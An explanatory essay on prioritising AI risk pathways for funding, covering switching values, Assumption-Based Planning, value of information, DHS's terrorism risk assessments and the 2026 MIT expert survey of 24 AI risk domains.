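# Ranking AI risks by whether they would change strategy, and testing the rankings against changed assumptions

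## How changed assumptions can reorder a list of risks

AI could contribute to serious harm by several routes, and nobody has the money or staff to work on all of them at once. Governments, AI companies, charitable funders and forecasters therefore rank these risk pathways, which are causal routes from an AI capability or failure to a serious harm. For example, an AI system could help someone make a pathogen that causes an epidemic. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, distinguish misuse, where people set out to do harm with AI, from accidents, where a system does something its developers didn't want. They add structural risks, which arise from economic and political pressures, as when companies do less safety work to keep up with rivals.

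A common tool for ranking risks is the risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and consequence on the other. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend that AI companies use it to compare risks. But a risk's place on the grid does not settle its strategic priority, meaning whether it should get limited money, staff or attention first. That also depends on tractability, which is how much of the risk a given amount of effort would remove. Ranking risks by how much a given effort would reduce them can therefore produce quite a different order from ranking them by danger.

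### Three pathways in two orders

Suppose a funder can pay for only one defensive programme this year and is considering three pathways: an AI-assisted biological attack, an AI-assisted cyberattack, and a loss of human control over an AI system. Every number in the table is invented, and the unit of loss is arbitrary.

| Pathway | Yearly chance | Loss if it happens | Expected yearly loss | Share of the risk that spending removes | Benefit of spending |
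|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 20% | 2.0 |
| Cyberattack | 20% | 40 | 8 | 30% | 2.4 |
| Loss of control | 0.5% | 5,000 | 25 | 5% | 1.25 |

Expected loss is the chance multiplied by the loss. Loss of control has the highest expected loss by a wide margin, followed by biology and then cyber. The last column multiplies expected loss by the share that spending would remove, which reverses the order to cyber, biology, and loss of control. The expected-loss column is useful for judging how much danger there is, but the funder should use the last column.

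There are also reasons to distrust the last column. The 5% for loss of control is probably the least certain number in the table, since it estimates how much funding a young field of research would improve safety. The loss column also puts an epidemic, a run of crippled computer networks and a loss of human control on one scale, which requires a value judgement before anything can be estimated. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's manual for appraising public spending, warns officials against using summary scores to compare proposals that have different objectives. A funder with one budget for three different dangers still has to compare them, but it can find out which numbers its choice depends on.

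### Switching values

The simplest check is a one-at-a-time sensitivity test, in which the analyst varies one factor, holds the others constant, and records how much the result changes. *Steps in Performing a Sensitivity Analysis*, the US Government Accountability Office's guidance on estimating programme costs, describes this method.

Besides knowing how far the result moves, a funder needs to know the switching value, which HM Treasury also asks for. This is the value an input would have to reach before the preferred option stopped being worth choosing. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) shows the difference on a made-up project with an initial investment of £2 million and a net value to society of about £582,000. Raising its equipment costs by 40% cuts the net value by about a quarter, to £432,000, and the project is still worth doing. The initial investment has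 a switching value of £2.58 million, so an overrun of 29% would wipe out the whole benefit. Equipment costs would have to rise by about 155% to have the same effect.

In the three-pathway example, the funder currently chooses cyber, which has a benefit of 2.4. The benefit of spending on biology is 200 times the yearly chance of an attack (a loss of 1,000 multiplied by the 20% that spending removes), so it would equal cyber's if that chance rose to 1.2%. Because biology's benefit is the product of three inputs, a 20% rise in any one of them would have the same effect. Loss of control would need a much larger change to match cyber, with either its chance rising from 0.5% to 0.96% or the share that spending removes rising from 5% to 9.6%.

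Whether the choice is safe on that side depends on how the switching value compares with the spread of credible estimates. If informed people put the yearly chance of losing control anywhere between 0.05% and 5%, a near-doubling is well within their disagreement, and an adviser who believes 1% would already send the money to that risk. The biological threshold is closer in percentage terms, but it could be the less likely of the two to be crossed if the evidence narrowed that chance to a small range.

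### Assumption-Based Planning

This arithmetic works only on assumptions that have been written down, and planners leave many of theirs unstated. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research institute, developed Assumption-Based Planning for the US Army as the Cold War was ending. The Army's long-range planners had been projecting trends to a likely future, but after the Soviet empire collapsed, no single future seemed very likely.

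The method starts from an existing plan. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies the plan, and counts it as important only if its negation would significantly change the plan. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside allied forces and spent heavily on preparing to do so, but this assumption failed the test because the Army's plans would stay the same if it had to fight alone on some occasion. The assumption that American long-range weapons would work passed, because the whole operational concept depended on them. Dewar's 2002 book on the method, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, renamed important assumptions "load-bearing".

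Planners then ask which of these assumptions are vulnerable, meaning that a plausible event could break them within the period the plan covers. This requires planners to consider what could happen rather than predict what will. For the Army, the RAND team told 16 experts to imagine waking from a 30-year sleep. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing what the Army now did. The questions showed which changes the experts thought would matter. The team compared these changes with 23 assumptions it had drawn from planning documents and interviews, eight of them unstated, and carried four of the assumptions forward. All the experts worked at RAND, and almost half were serving officers on assignment there, so the exercise could easily have missed changes that people with those backgrounds would not think to ask about.

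Each vulnerable assumption gets one or more signposts, which are observable events chosen in advance to show that the assumption is failing. A good signpost is unambiguous and hard to fake. Dewar and colleagues found it easy to name signposts for weapons, where a rival's public demonstration of a counter-stealth system would be plain evidence. It was much harder for the assumption that the United States would go on acting as the world's policeman, and they could not name any single incident that would settle the matter.

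A shaping action tries to control whether an assumption holds, and a hedging action prepares for its failure. In Dewar's example, someone is relying on an unreliable car for a dinner date on Friday. Taking the car to a garage is shaping, and asking the neighbour today whether theirs would be free on Friday is hedging. The two can work against each other. Someone facing a wild animal could hedge against an attack by backing away to get a head start, but that may provoke the animal, so they should stand still and look fierce.

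Applied to the invented example, one row of an assumption list might read as follows.

| Assumption | Evidence | Signpost | What changes if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The yearly chance of an AI-assisted biological attack stays below 1.2% | Expert estimates centred on 1% (invented) | In a controlled trial, novices with an AI system complete laboratory work that used to need a specialist | The next round of money goes to biological defence instead of cyber defence |

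The signpost is evidence about only one reason for thinking an attack is unlikely, the difficulty of the work. A funder would still have to judge how much one such trial should change the 1% estimate.

The row also helps the funder decide when to act. Dewar and colleagues ask whether a warning will come early enough for the response to take effect. Where no warning is likely, they ask whether the organisation could respond quickly after the failure. If the answers are discouraging, planners should consider acting now. Suppose a vaccine stockpile takes three years to build and the signpost would give one year's notice. The funder then cannot wait for the signpost, even though cyber defence is still the better use of money on current estimates. It might spend a small part of the budget on shortening the build time.

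Such a row is also useful inside a large organisation. Popper (2022), in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, describes what the economist Herbert Simon called uncertainty absorption. Junior analysts know how uncertain their sources are, but they pass only their synthesis up to their superiors, and the doubts are lost in the process. A minister given the recommendation "cyber first" cannot tell that it depends on a probability being 1.0% rather than 1.3%, unless the row comes with it.

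Dewar and colleagues tried the method on a ranked list of everything the Army might modernise, which officials had compiled without any limit on cost. They got almost nothing from it. With unlimited money the Army would have done everything on the list, so the order didn't matter and the only assumptions they could find were very general. A ranking of AI risks with no budget attached has the same defect. It is hard to say which assumptions the ranking depends on until somebody has to leave something out.

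It is difficult to establish whether the method improves plans. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing done in the short term can prove it, and that watching a plan over time can do so only if a competing plan runs in parallel. They ask instead whether planners find the method useful. In one of Dewar's cases, a manufacturer's head of planning was surprised to hear, in late 2000, that the firm's plans assumed an endless boom. The market turned before the firm had fully considered a downturn. The case is decent evidence that organisations make assumptions they have not noticed, but weaker evidence that pointing them out changes what happens next.

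### What it is worth to find out

A funder who doubts the 1% figure could pay for research before choosing. The value of information is the expected gain from learning a fact before making the choice. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) treats it as the most a decision maker would pay to know the fact before acting, and notes that for perfect information it is never negative. A decision maker can always ignore the answer. Written out, with E for a probability-weighted average:

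value of learning X = E[ best option's expected benefit, given X ] − expected benefit of the option that looks best now

Suppose the yearly chance of a biological attack is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%. The average is still 1%, so without research the funder picks cyber and expects a yield of 2.4. If research shows the chance is 0.5%, biology would yield only 1.0, and the funder stays with cyber. If it shows 1.5%, biology would yield 3.0, and the funder switches. The expected yield with research is therefore the average of 2.4 and 3.0, which is 2.7, or 0.3 more than without it.

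Now suppose the chance is either 0.9% or 1.1%. Biology would yield 1.8 or 2.2, and cyber would stay first either way, so knowing which figure is right is worth nothing. The research might be excellent and might improve the forecast, but it wouldn't change where the money goes.

These figures are upper limits, because real studies make mistakes. If a study in the wider case is right 80% of the time and reports the higher chance, the funder should expect 2.6 from biology instead of 3.0. This lowers the study's value from 0.3 to 0.1. A study that is right 70% of the time has no value, because even a report of the higher chance would only make biology equal to cyber.

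The input that changes the estimate most can be the least useful to learn. Suppose the chance of losing control is equally likely to be 0.25% or 0.75%. Learning which is correct would change the total expected loss across the three pathways from 43 to either 30.5 or 55.5. Learning whether the biological chance is 0.5% or 1.5% would change it only to 38 or 48. Yet learning the chance of losing control would not help this funder choose where to spend, because even at 0.75%, spending on that pathway yields under 1.9.

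Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, describe the same pattern in Switzerland's search for a nuclear waste burial site. Geologists compared three sites partly on the chance that erosion would expose the waste within a million years. Some uncertain factors may greatly change that chance without changing which site is best, while others that affect it less may be more likely to change the choice. They argue that further study should focus on the factors that could change the choice.

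They also give a worked example with three flood-style protection systems, each stronger and more expensive than the last. The middle system is the best value. Learning the exact strength of the most expensive system is worth nothing, since even a perfect version would cost too much. Learning the strength of the middle system is worth €81,000. Learning the strength of the cheapest system, which the planners would otherwise reject, is worth the most, at €459,000. Research on a rejected option can therefore be the most valuable, provided the option was close to being chosen.

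That closeness is central to the approach of Chávez and Henrion (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of the Value of Information in Monte Carlo Models*, who work with the gap in value between the best option and the runner-up. The gap is usually positive, and information earns its keep only in the cases where it turns out negative. They criticise analysts who rank uncertain inputs by how strongly each one correlates with a model's output, because an input can score high on that test and never affect the decision. (Some forecasting studies use "value of information" for the expected change in a forecast, which is closer to what the correlation test measures.)

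### When assumptions fail together

Every test so far has changed one input and held the rest fixed. Chávez and Henrion object that such tests miss interactions. The three-pathway example shows how. If the chance of a biological attack rises from 1% to 1.15%, biology yields 2.3, still behind cyber at 2.4. If the chance stays at 1% but cyber defences remove 26% of the risk instead of 30%, cyber yields 2.08, still ahead of biology at 2.0. A funder who ran the two tests separately would report that cyber stayed ahead in both. If both changes happen together, biology leads by 2.3 to 2.08.

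A joint sensitivity test changes several inputs together. It matters most when the inputs share a cause, as they plausibly do with AI. A new model that could complete long technical projects without help might make a biological attack more likely and also help hackers get past the defences the funder pays for. The assumptions about the likelihood of an attack and the strength of the defences would then become wrong at about the same time, even if they are listed separately.

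Testing every combination of failed assumptions is difficult in practice because there are so many. With M vulnerable assumptions, one or more can fail in 2^M − 1 ways, or 1,023 ways for ten assumptions. Dewar and colleagues advise planners to take assumptions one at a time and to examine a combination only when someone can show clearly that it needs special attention. That advice is sensible for planners who must write out a full scenario and a response for each case. It is riskier for a ranking that a computer can recalculate in a moment, and riskier still where one advance in AI could undermine several assumptions at once.

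The value of research also depends on how the inputs are correlated. Suppose the biological chance is equally likely to be 0.85% or 1.15%, and the share of cyber risk that spending removes is equally likely to be 26% or 34%. If the two are independent, learning only one of them is worth nothing, because cyber stays first either way. Learning both is worth 0.055, because one time in four the biological chance is 1.15% and the cyber share is 26%, and switching to biology then gains 0.22.

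If the two instead share a common cause, so that the higher biological chance always comes with the weaker cyber defence, they occur together half the time and the value of learning both doubles to 0.11. Either fact then reveals the other, so the funder needs to pay for only one study. If the higher biological chance always came with the stronger cyber defence, both studies together would be worth nothing. Straub and colleagues make the general point that the value of learning several inputs together can be larger or smaller than the sum of their separate values. A research programme that scores its questions one by one can therefore drop two questions that matter as a pair, or pay twice for the same answer.

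Koessler and Schuett suggest one tool for this, cross-impact analysis, in which experts judge how likely each event is and how the events affect one another. HM Treasury suggests Monte Carlo analysis for costly and risky proposals with several uncertain inputs. A computer draws values for all the inputs at once, many thousands of times, and the analyst counts how often each option comes out best. The count is reliable only if the simulation reflects how the inputs are linked. In the example above, a simulation that drew the two numbers independently would put biology ahead in a quarter of its runs, but the true share under a common cause is half.

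Both tools also need probabilities that the parties will accept. Popper argues that prediction from models fails when systems are complex and people disagree about what the evidence means, which is when leaders most want it. Planners call these conditions deep uncertainty. To deal with them, planners can use Robust Decision Making, another method associated with RAND, to look for plans that perform acceptably across many combinations of assumptions.

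## Ranking terrorism threats for the US Department of Homeland Security

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has to divide one budget among dangers as different as anthrax attacks, hurricanes and computer intrusions. Its efforts to rank them are the best-documented earlier attempt to turn a list of threats into a plan for defence spending. Much of that work started from a formula:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

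The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), by a committee of scientists advising the US government, uses floods to explain the terms. Threat is the yearly chance that a river reaches a given flow, vulnerability is the chance that the levee fails under that flow, and consequence is the damage if it does. For terrorism, threat is the chance that someone attempts a particular attack, and vulnerability is the chance that the attempt succeeds. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) applies the formula's three terms to AI.

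The committee considered the department's models for floods, earthquakes and hurricanes close to the state of the art, because long records let analysts check them against real events. Even so, these models' estimates are often uncertain by a factor of three to ten. Terrorism has no comparable record, and terrorists, unlike natural hazards, can study defenses before choosing where to strike.

### The 2006 bioterrorism assessment

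In April 2004 a presidential directive told DHS to assess biological threats every two years to guide investment in research, planning and preparedness. DHS completed the first assessment in January 2006. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) describes how it worked. All five authors had served on the National Research Council committee that reviewed the assessment at the department's request.

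The contractor, Battelle, built an event tree, a branching diagram that runs from a terrorist's decision to attack through to the harm. Dozens of biological weapons experts supplied probabilities for the branches, such as which target and pathogen the terrorists would choose and whether they would manage to acquire the pathogen. Computer models estimated the consequences. The team multiplied the probabilities along each path by the harm at its end to get the expected loss from that scenario. It used these losses to rank 28 agents, 27 of them natural pathogens and one an engineered, drug-resistant form of anthrax.

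DHS reported each agent's risk as a share of the total, which it set to 100. These shares are enough to rank the agents, but not to judge whether a countermeasure is worth its price. A vaccine against an agent with 20% of the risk is worth far more if the total is 10,000 expected deaths a year than if it is 10.

The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) lists mathematical mistakes, models more detailed than the data could support, and doubts about how DHS had represented terrorists. Parnell and colleagues put the representation of terrorists first. Experts had assigned probabilities to terrorists' decisions as they might to an earthquake or a reactor failure. The committee thought the analysis should calculate these probabilities from a model of what terrorists want and can see, instead of taking them as fixed inputs. It unanimously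 judged the assessment unsuitable for managing risk.

Parnell and colleagues illustrate the fault with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts using the same method would have given small probabilities to terrorists choosing the World Trade Center and to their using planes as weapons. Multiplying these probabilities would have made the risk look insignificant. The example is only partly convincing, because any scenario described in enough detail has a small probability, and an analyst can add up many such scenarios. The more serious problem arises when someone uses the ranking to decide how to spend money.

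### An attacker who can see the defences

Suppose a city expects one attempted attack a year, on either its railway station or its stadium. Experts estimate a 60% chance that the target will be the station and a 40% chance that it will be the stadium. An attempt at either place succeeds half the time, and a successful attack causes a loss of 100 at the station or 80 at the stadium. These numbers are invented. By the formula, the station ranks first, with a risk of 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 = 30, compared with 0.4 × 0.5 × 80 = 16 for the stadium.

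The city can afford only one of two defences. Guards at the station would cut an attacker's chance of success there from 50% to 10%. Better emergency care would reduce the loss from a successful attack at either place by 30%.

| Spending | Expected loss if the odds stay at 60:40 | Expected loss if an attacker avoids the guards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46 | 46 |
| Guards at the station | 22 | 40 |
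| Emergency care | 32.2 | 32.2 |

If the odds stay fixed at the experts' estimate of 60:40, guards are clearly the better purchase. But an attacker who sees them can go to the stadium, where an attempt still has an expected loss of 40. The estimate may have been accurate when the experts gave it, but buying the guards made it wrong. The guards then save only 6 instead of 24, so emergency care, which saves 13.8 and gives the attacker no reason to move, becomes the better choice. Guards stay ahead only while the chance of an attack on the stadium is below the switching value of 74%.

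The National Research Council noted in 2010 that fixed probabilities overstate the value of a defence if attackers can switch targets, but understate it if the defence deters them. If the guards led the attacker to give up altogether, the expected loss would be zero, not 22.

Parnell and colleagues describe three kinds of model that could deal with this. The first treats the choices of terrorists and the government as decisions, and things like the success of an attack as chance events. In the second, the government invests in defences, the attacker responds to what it can see, and the government then reacts with the resources it has bought. The third uses game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, and allows the consequences to vary at random.

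### The department's reply

DHS disputed much of the criticism. In a technical reply to a draft of the 2008 report, DHS (2008) argued that the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had already considered terrorists' aims and reasoning. It said that one committee member had defended this possibility at a 2007 meeting. DHS had also polled outside risk experts and concluded that specialists disagreed about whether to use fixed probabilities for terrorism.

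The department's best argument was that the committee's proposed models assumed terrorists could identify the most damaging attack, when even the US government, after a decade of modelling, could not always predict the consequences of a biological attack. A realistic model would need to represent what terrorists believed an attack would achieve, and the department had no data on those beliefs.

DHS acknowledged one mathematical mistake and said it had no effect on the relative risks. It argued that the committee had reviewed the wrong disease model, one proposed for the 2008 assessment. It also pointed to a simpler parallel analysis that scored the agents on several criteria and confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities. DHS said it reported shares because senior officials had asked for relative risk, and that it could easily restore the original numbers.

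This is a reasonable defence of the estimates, but it doesn't show that the ranking is a good guide to spending. Analysts can allow for an intelligent enemy when they judge today's odds. But once the government has stockpiled a vaccine against the top-ranked agent, someone has to ask them again or model how the enemy would respond. Agreement between two methods is little help if both describe how the attacker would behave before the government buys the vaccine.

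How much this matters depends on whether attackers notice a defence and can work around it. A group that has spent years learning to grow one pathogen may find it hard to switch to another, although AI could make switching easier. The key assumption is therefore how easily attackers can switch, which a list of 28 agents ranked by risk does not show.

DHS did plan to explore some of the alternatives. Two years later, the National Research Council concluded that threat, vulnerability and consequence were a suitable framework for thinking about risk, but that multiplying them was not an adequate way to calculate terrorism risk, because a change in one can alter the others. The council recommended that DHS explore attacker-defender models and methods that update probabilities as evidence arrives, but acknowledged that full game-theoretic models could not yet handle realistically complex problems.

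The Federal Emergency Management Agency, the part of DHS that runs many of its grants, had already tried a simpler approach. It cut the weight of threat in some grant formulas from 0.20 to 0.10 so that priorities would depend less on assumptions about attackers. The lower weight reduces the effect of good threat estimates as well as bad ones.

### Ranking by deliberation

Even a perfect model of attackers wouldn't settle how to compare deaths with economic damage or a loss of public confidence. In the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks, which researchers first developed for health and safety, participants receive a common set of facts and then make that comparison themselves. *Homeland Security National Risk Characterization* (Willis, Tighe and colleagues, 2018) identifies three reasons people disagree about priorities: they may define a hazard differently, have different or mistaken information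 about it, or care about different harms. The method is meant to remove the first two sources of disagreement and preserve the third.

Russell Lundberg and Henry Willis applied the method to homeland security in three workshops in late 2012, one in Pittsburgh and two in the Los Angeles area. The 26 participants were members of the public, recruited mostly through online advertisements, and were not a representative sample. RAND's *Overview of the Homeland Security National Risk Characterization* describes the procedure and the main results.

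The researchers chose ten hazards and described each in a short summary sheet, using the same 17 attributes. Most of the attributes were consequences, such as average yearly deaths, the most deaths in a single event, economic damage, psychological harm and disruption of government. Others, such as whether the hazard is natural and how well scientists understand it, affect how people see a risk.

Each workshop lasted five to six hours. Participants read the sheets and individually ranked the hazards. They then ranked the attributes by importance, and the organisers calculated the order of hazards that those preferences implied. Each participant compared this order with their first ranking and revised their ranking. The group then discussed the hazards and produced a joint ranking. Finally, each participant gave another individual ranking, which could differ from the group's.

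RAND also had results from an online survey of 528 people in May 2013, weighted to represent the country. Respondents saw a written summary and a data table but had no group discussion. In the table below, a lower number means greater concern.

| Hazard | Average rank, workshops | Average rank, survey |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| Hurricane | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| Earthquake | 3.4 | 6.0 |
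| Tornado | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| Terrorist nuclear detonation | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Terrorist bombing | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| Toxic industrial accident | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| Oil spill | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| Anthrax attack | 8.8 | 6.5 |
| Cyberattack | 9.2 | 5.0 |

Participants agreed more by the end of each workshop. The average correlation between two people's rankings, where 1 means an identical order, rose from 0.29 to 0.77 in Pittsburgh. In the other two workshops it rose from 0.44 to 0.54 and from 0.15 to 0.54. Some of this may have been conformity, since the group's ranking had almost twice the weight of a person's own first ranking in predicting that person's final ranking. But participants rated the openness of the discussion at 5.2 out of 6.

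The groups disagreed most about a terrorist nuclear detonation, which they ranked third, first and sixth. Some participants thought it very unlikely because only a state had ever used a nuclear weapon. Others expected terrorists to get such weapons eventually. They disagreed about probability, not values, and the summary sheets could not settle the question because there was so little evidence.

The order was much less stable across methods. Cyberattack ranked last in the workshops and fourth in the survey, while terrorist bombing ranked sixth in the workshops and first in the survey. RAND attributes the difference to slower and better-informed thinking in the workshops, where the rankings followed the data more closely. The workshop rankings had a correlation of 0.83 with a ranking by average yearly deaths, compared with 0.35 for the survey. RAND's explanation is plausible, but the two exercises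 also used different people, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of deliberation. All the workshop participants read the same sheets, so their agreement doesn't test the estimates on those sheets. The estimates date from 2012 or earlier, so cyberattack's last place is a poor guide to the risk from attacks that use AI agents today.

### AI in national risk assessments

In 2016 DHS asked RAND to help with its next Homeland Security National Risk Characterization, an assessment meant to inform the department's strategy and budget. The Government Accountability Office had criticised DHS for documenting the methods of an earlier strategy review too poorly for anyone to test the assumptions. Willis and colleagues adapted the deliberative method's steps for choosing and describing hazards, and wrote a summary sheet for each of 28 threats and hazards. The sheets are in a restricted volume,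 and the public report contains no ranking. Willis and colleagues add that DHS would still need to find out where its current efforts were out of proportion to the risk and how it could reduce the risk further.

AI is not among the 28, which appear to be the latest public US list of this kind. The screening rules would also make AI hard to add, because they exclude developments that act by changing other hazards. The example given is climate change, which can increase exposure to floods and hurricanes. AI that makes cyberattacks easier would probably be excluded for the same reason.

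A newer list may come from the National Risk Register for infrastructure, which an executive order created in March 2025 to guide spending and planning, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025). The White House's *2026 National Resilience Strategy* (2026) calls for targeted investments with measurable returns, which is closer to ranking risks by the benefit of spending than by danger alone.

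The UK Government published its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) in July. Its accompanying *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) plots the register's 95 risks, counting linked scenarios, on a matrix of likelihood and impact. Officials assess malicious risks over two years and other risks over five, because malicious threats can change faster. The shorter period helps keep the estimates current, but it doesn't show how an attacker would respond to a particular defence. Successful policy can also change the list. Defence Online (2026) reports that the government removed disruption to Russian gas supplies from the register after Britain reduced its dependence on them.

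AI has no position of its own on the British matrix. The government treats it as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge instead of a sudden emergency, and assesses such risks by a separate method. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 of them, including the use and capability of AI. The minister Dan Jarvis answered a parliamentary question from February 2026 about whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he replied that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk. AI kept that status in the 2026 edition.

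AI enters the matrix indirectly. The officials responsible for each acute risk must show how chronic risks, including AI, make it worse, and the UK Government notes that AI can speed up cyberattacks and let less skilled attackers carry them out. The 2026 register adds entries for cyberattacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems. A planner can compare each of these attacks with a flood or a pandemic, but the matrix doesn't show which entries would rise together if AI advanced faster than the assessors expected.

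## The 2026 MIT survey of 272 experts on 24 AI risks

A survey from June 2026 compares 24 AI risks on a single scale, whereas Britain's risk register has no separate entry for AI. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts how likely each risk was to cause different amounts of harm by 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing how others answered and why. Participants in RAND's homeland security workshops had discussed the hazards face to face. Anonymity makes it harder to defer to a senior colleague, though people can still move towards the average after seeing it.

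### How the survey worked

The core team, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, found participants through direct invitations, recommendations, a public sign-up form and professional networks. Of the 826 people it invited directly or on a recommendation, 163 completed the survey. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people finished all of them. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work and reviewed the design, but had no influence on the analysis.

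The 24 risks come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, whose compilers sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into the following domains.

| Group | Risk domains |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security vulnerabilities in AI systems |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of consensus reality |
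| Malicious use | Disinformation and influence; weapons and cyberattacks; fraud and scams |
| Human–computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
| Society and environment | Power centralisation; inequality and unemployment; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system failures | AI misalignment; dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare; multi-agent risks |

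"Competitive dynamics" means a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. "AI misalignment" means AI systems acting against human goals or values. "Weapons and cyberattacks" means people deliberately using AI to attack others, while "dangerous capabilities" covers abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident.

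Experts rated only the domains they said they knew. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The levels covered ten kinds of harm, including damage to infrastructure, the environment, civil rights and democracy. The thresholds for physical harm and financial loss were as follows.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
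|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their current practices and add no further measures. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risks. Saeri and colleagues kept the second description short because they feared that a specific budget would anchor people's answers, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

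### Main results

Under business as usual, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 domains. With pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10%. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were at 12% each, and power centralisation was at 11%, as was inequality and unemployment. No domain fell below 5%.

Combining these figures into a forecast would be a mistake. The experts did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe, and Saeri and colleagues warn that the outcomes are probably correlated. The chance therefore can't be calculated by treating the outcomes as independent, which would give 85% for 18 catastrophes with a 10% chance each. The domains also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under dangerous capabilities and also under weapons and cyberattacks.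 Some domains cause others, and one expert put the chance of catastrophe from governance failure at 40% partly because it leads to racing and unsafe deployment. A funder who divided a budget in proportion to the 24 figures could therefore pay for the same danger several times.

The domains are also too broad for some decisions. "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes everything from a state's autonomous weapons to a lone hacker with a commercial AI tool. It doesn't help a funder choose between biological defence and cyber defence, because both fall under it.

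The experts also rated who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it. They considered AI users and the wider public the most vulnerable, and gave most responsibility to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI. They rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors.

### Five ways to order the risks

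Saeri and colleagues' headline ranking uses a severity score. According to *Severity × Likelihood*, a page by MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey, this score is the average of the five severity levels, weighted by the probability of each. Different risks can therefore have the same score. A risk with a 50% chance of substantial harm and a 50% chance of severe harm scores 3.5, even though it has no chance of causing a catastrophe. A risk with a 20% chance of minor harm, 30% of substantial, 30% of severe and 20% of catastrophic harm also scores 3.5. On this scale, the step from severe to catastrophic is no larger than the step from minor to substantial, although it could involve thousands of times more deaths.

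The table compares this score with the chance of catastrophe in each scenario, the drop between the two scenarios, and the share of all 272 experts who named the domain as one of their three greatest concerns. Both environmental harm figures and the 7% for false information come from PPC Land's news report on the survey, *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*. The first figure for misalignment is the sum of the published drop and the published result.

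| Domain | Severity score | Catastrophe, business as usual | Catastrophe, with mitigations | Drop, in points | Top-three concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 10 | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 9 | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 7 | 23.5% |
| Environmental harm | Not in top five | 17% | 12% | 5 | Not in top five |
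| AI misalignment | Not in top five | About 17% | 9% | 8 | Not in top five |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | 10 | Not in top five |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 7% | 6 | Not in top five |

Dangerous capabilities ranks near the top on every measure, as does weapons and cyberattacks. Power centralisation is close behind on most of them. The ranking of competitive dynamics varies much more. It ties for the highest severity score, but its chance of catastrophe falls to 7% with mitigations, below environmental harm and below inequality and unemployment. Environmental harm ranks higher with mitigations because experts expected them to make less difference to it. False information is fifth by severity, but at least seven domains have a higher chance of catastrophe under business as usual.

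The list of concerns is different again. Disinformation and influence (22.1%) and loss of consensus reality (21.6%) are in its top five, but not in the top five by severity. Overreliance on AI is eighth by concern and 20th by severity. Experts may have been thinking about harms that the scale captures poorly, or about well-publicised risks outside their own field.

Many of these differences in rank are small. Only 0.05 points separate the top five severity scores, on a scale from 1 to 5. The 95% confidence interval for catastrophe from dangerous capabilities runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, and the one for false information runs from 8.9% to 18.1%. The survey is better evidence that a group of risks is serious than that any one of them ranks first.

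### What counted as a catastrophe

MIT FutureTech told the experts to rate each risk by the highest level of severity it could reach in any of the ten kinds of harm. A risk with no plausible route to a million deaths could therefore count as catastrophic because of financial losses alone. If $100 billion in losses is as bad as a million deaths, each death counts for $100,000, far less than governments usually assume when they appraise safety measures.

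Worldwide losses can reach the $100 billion threshold without any single disaster. The team first set the threshold at $10 billion but raised it after pilot testing because some risks already did more damage than that each year. In the written comments on fraud and on cyberattacks, experts treated $20 billion a year as the catastrophic level, which adds up to $100 billion over five years. They thought losses involving AI had already passed that annual level.

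A few people who read the scale this way could raise the average a lot. Suppose one expert in ten believes the world has already passed the threshold and gives catastrophe a 100% probability, while the other nine give it 2%. The average would be nearly 12%, which would put the domain above the 10% line.

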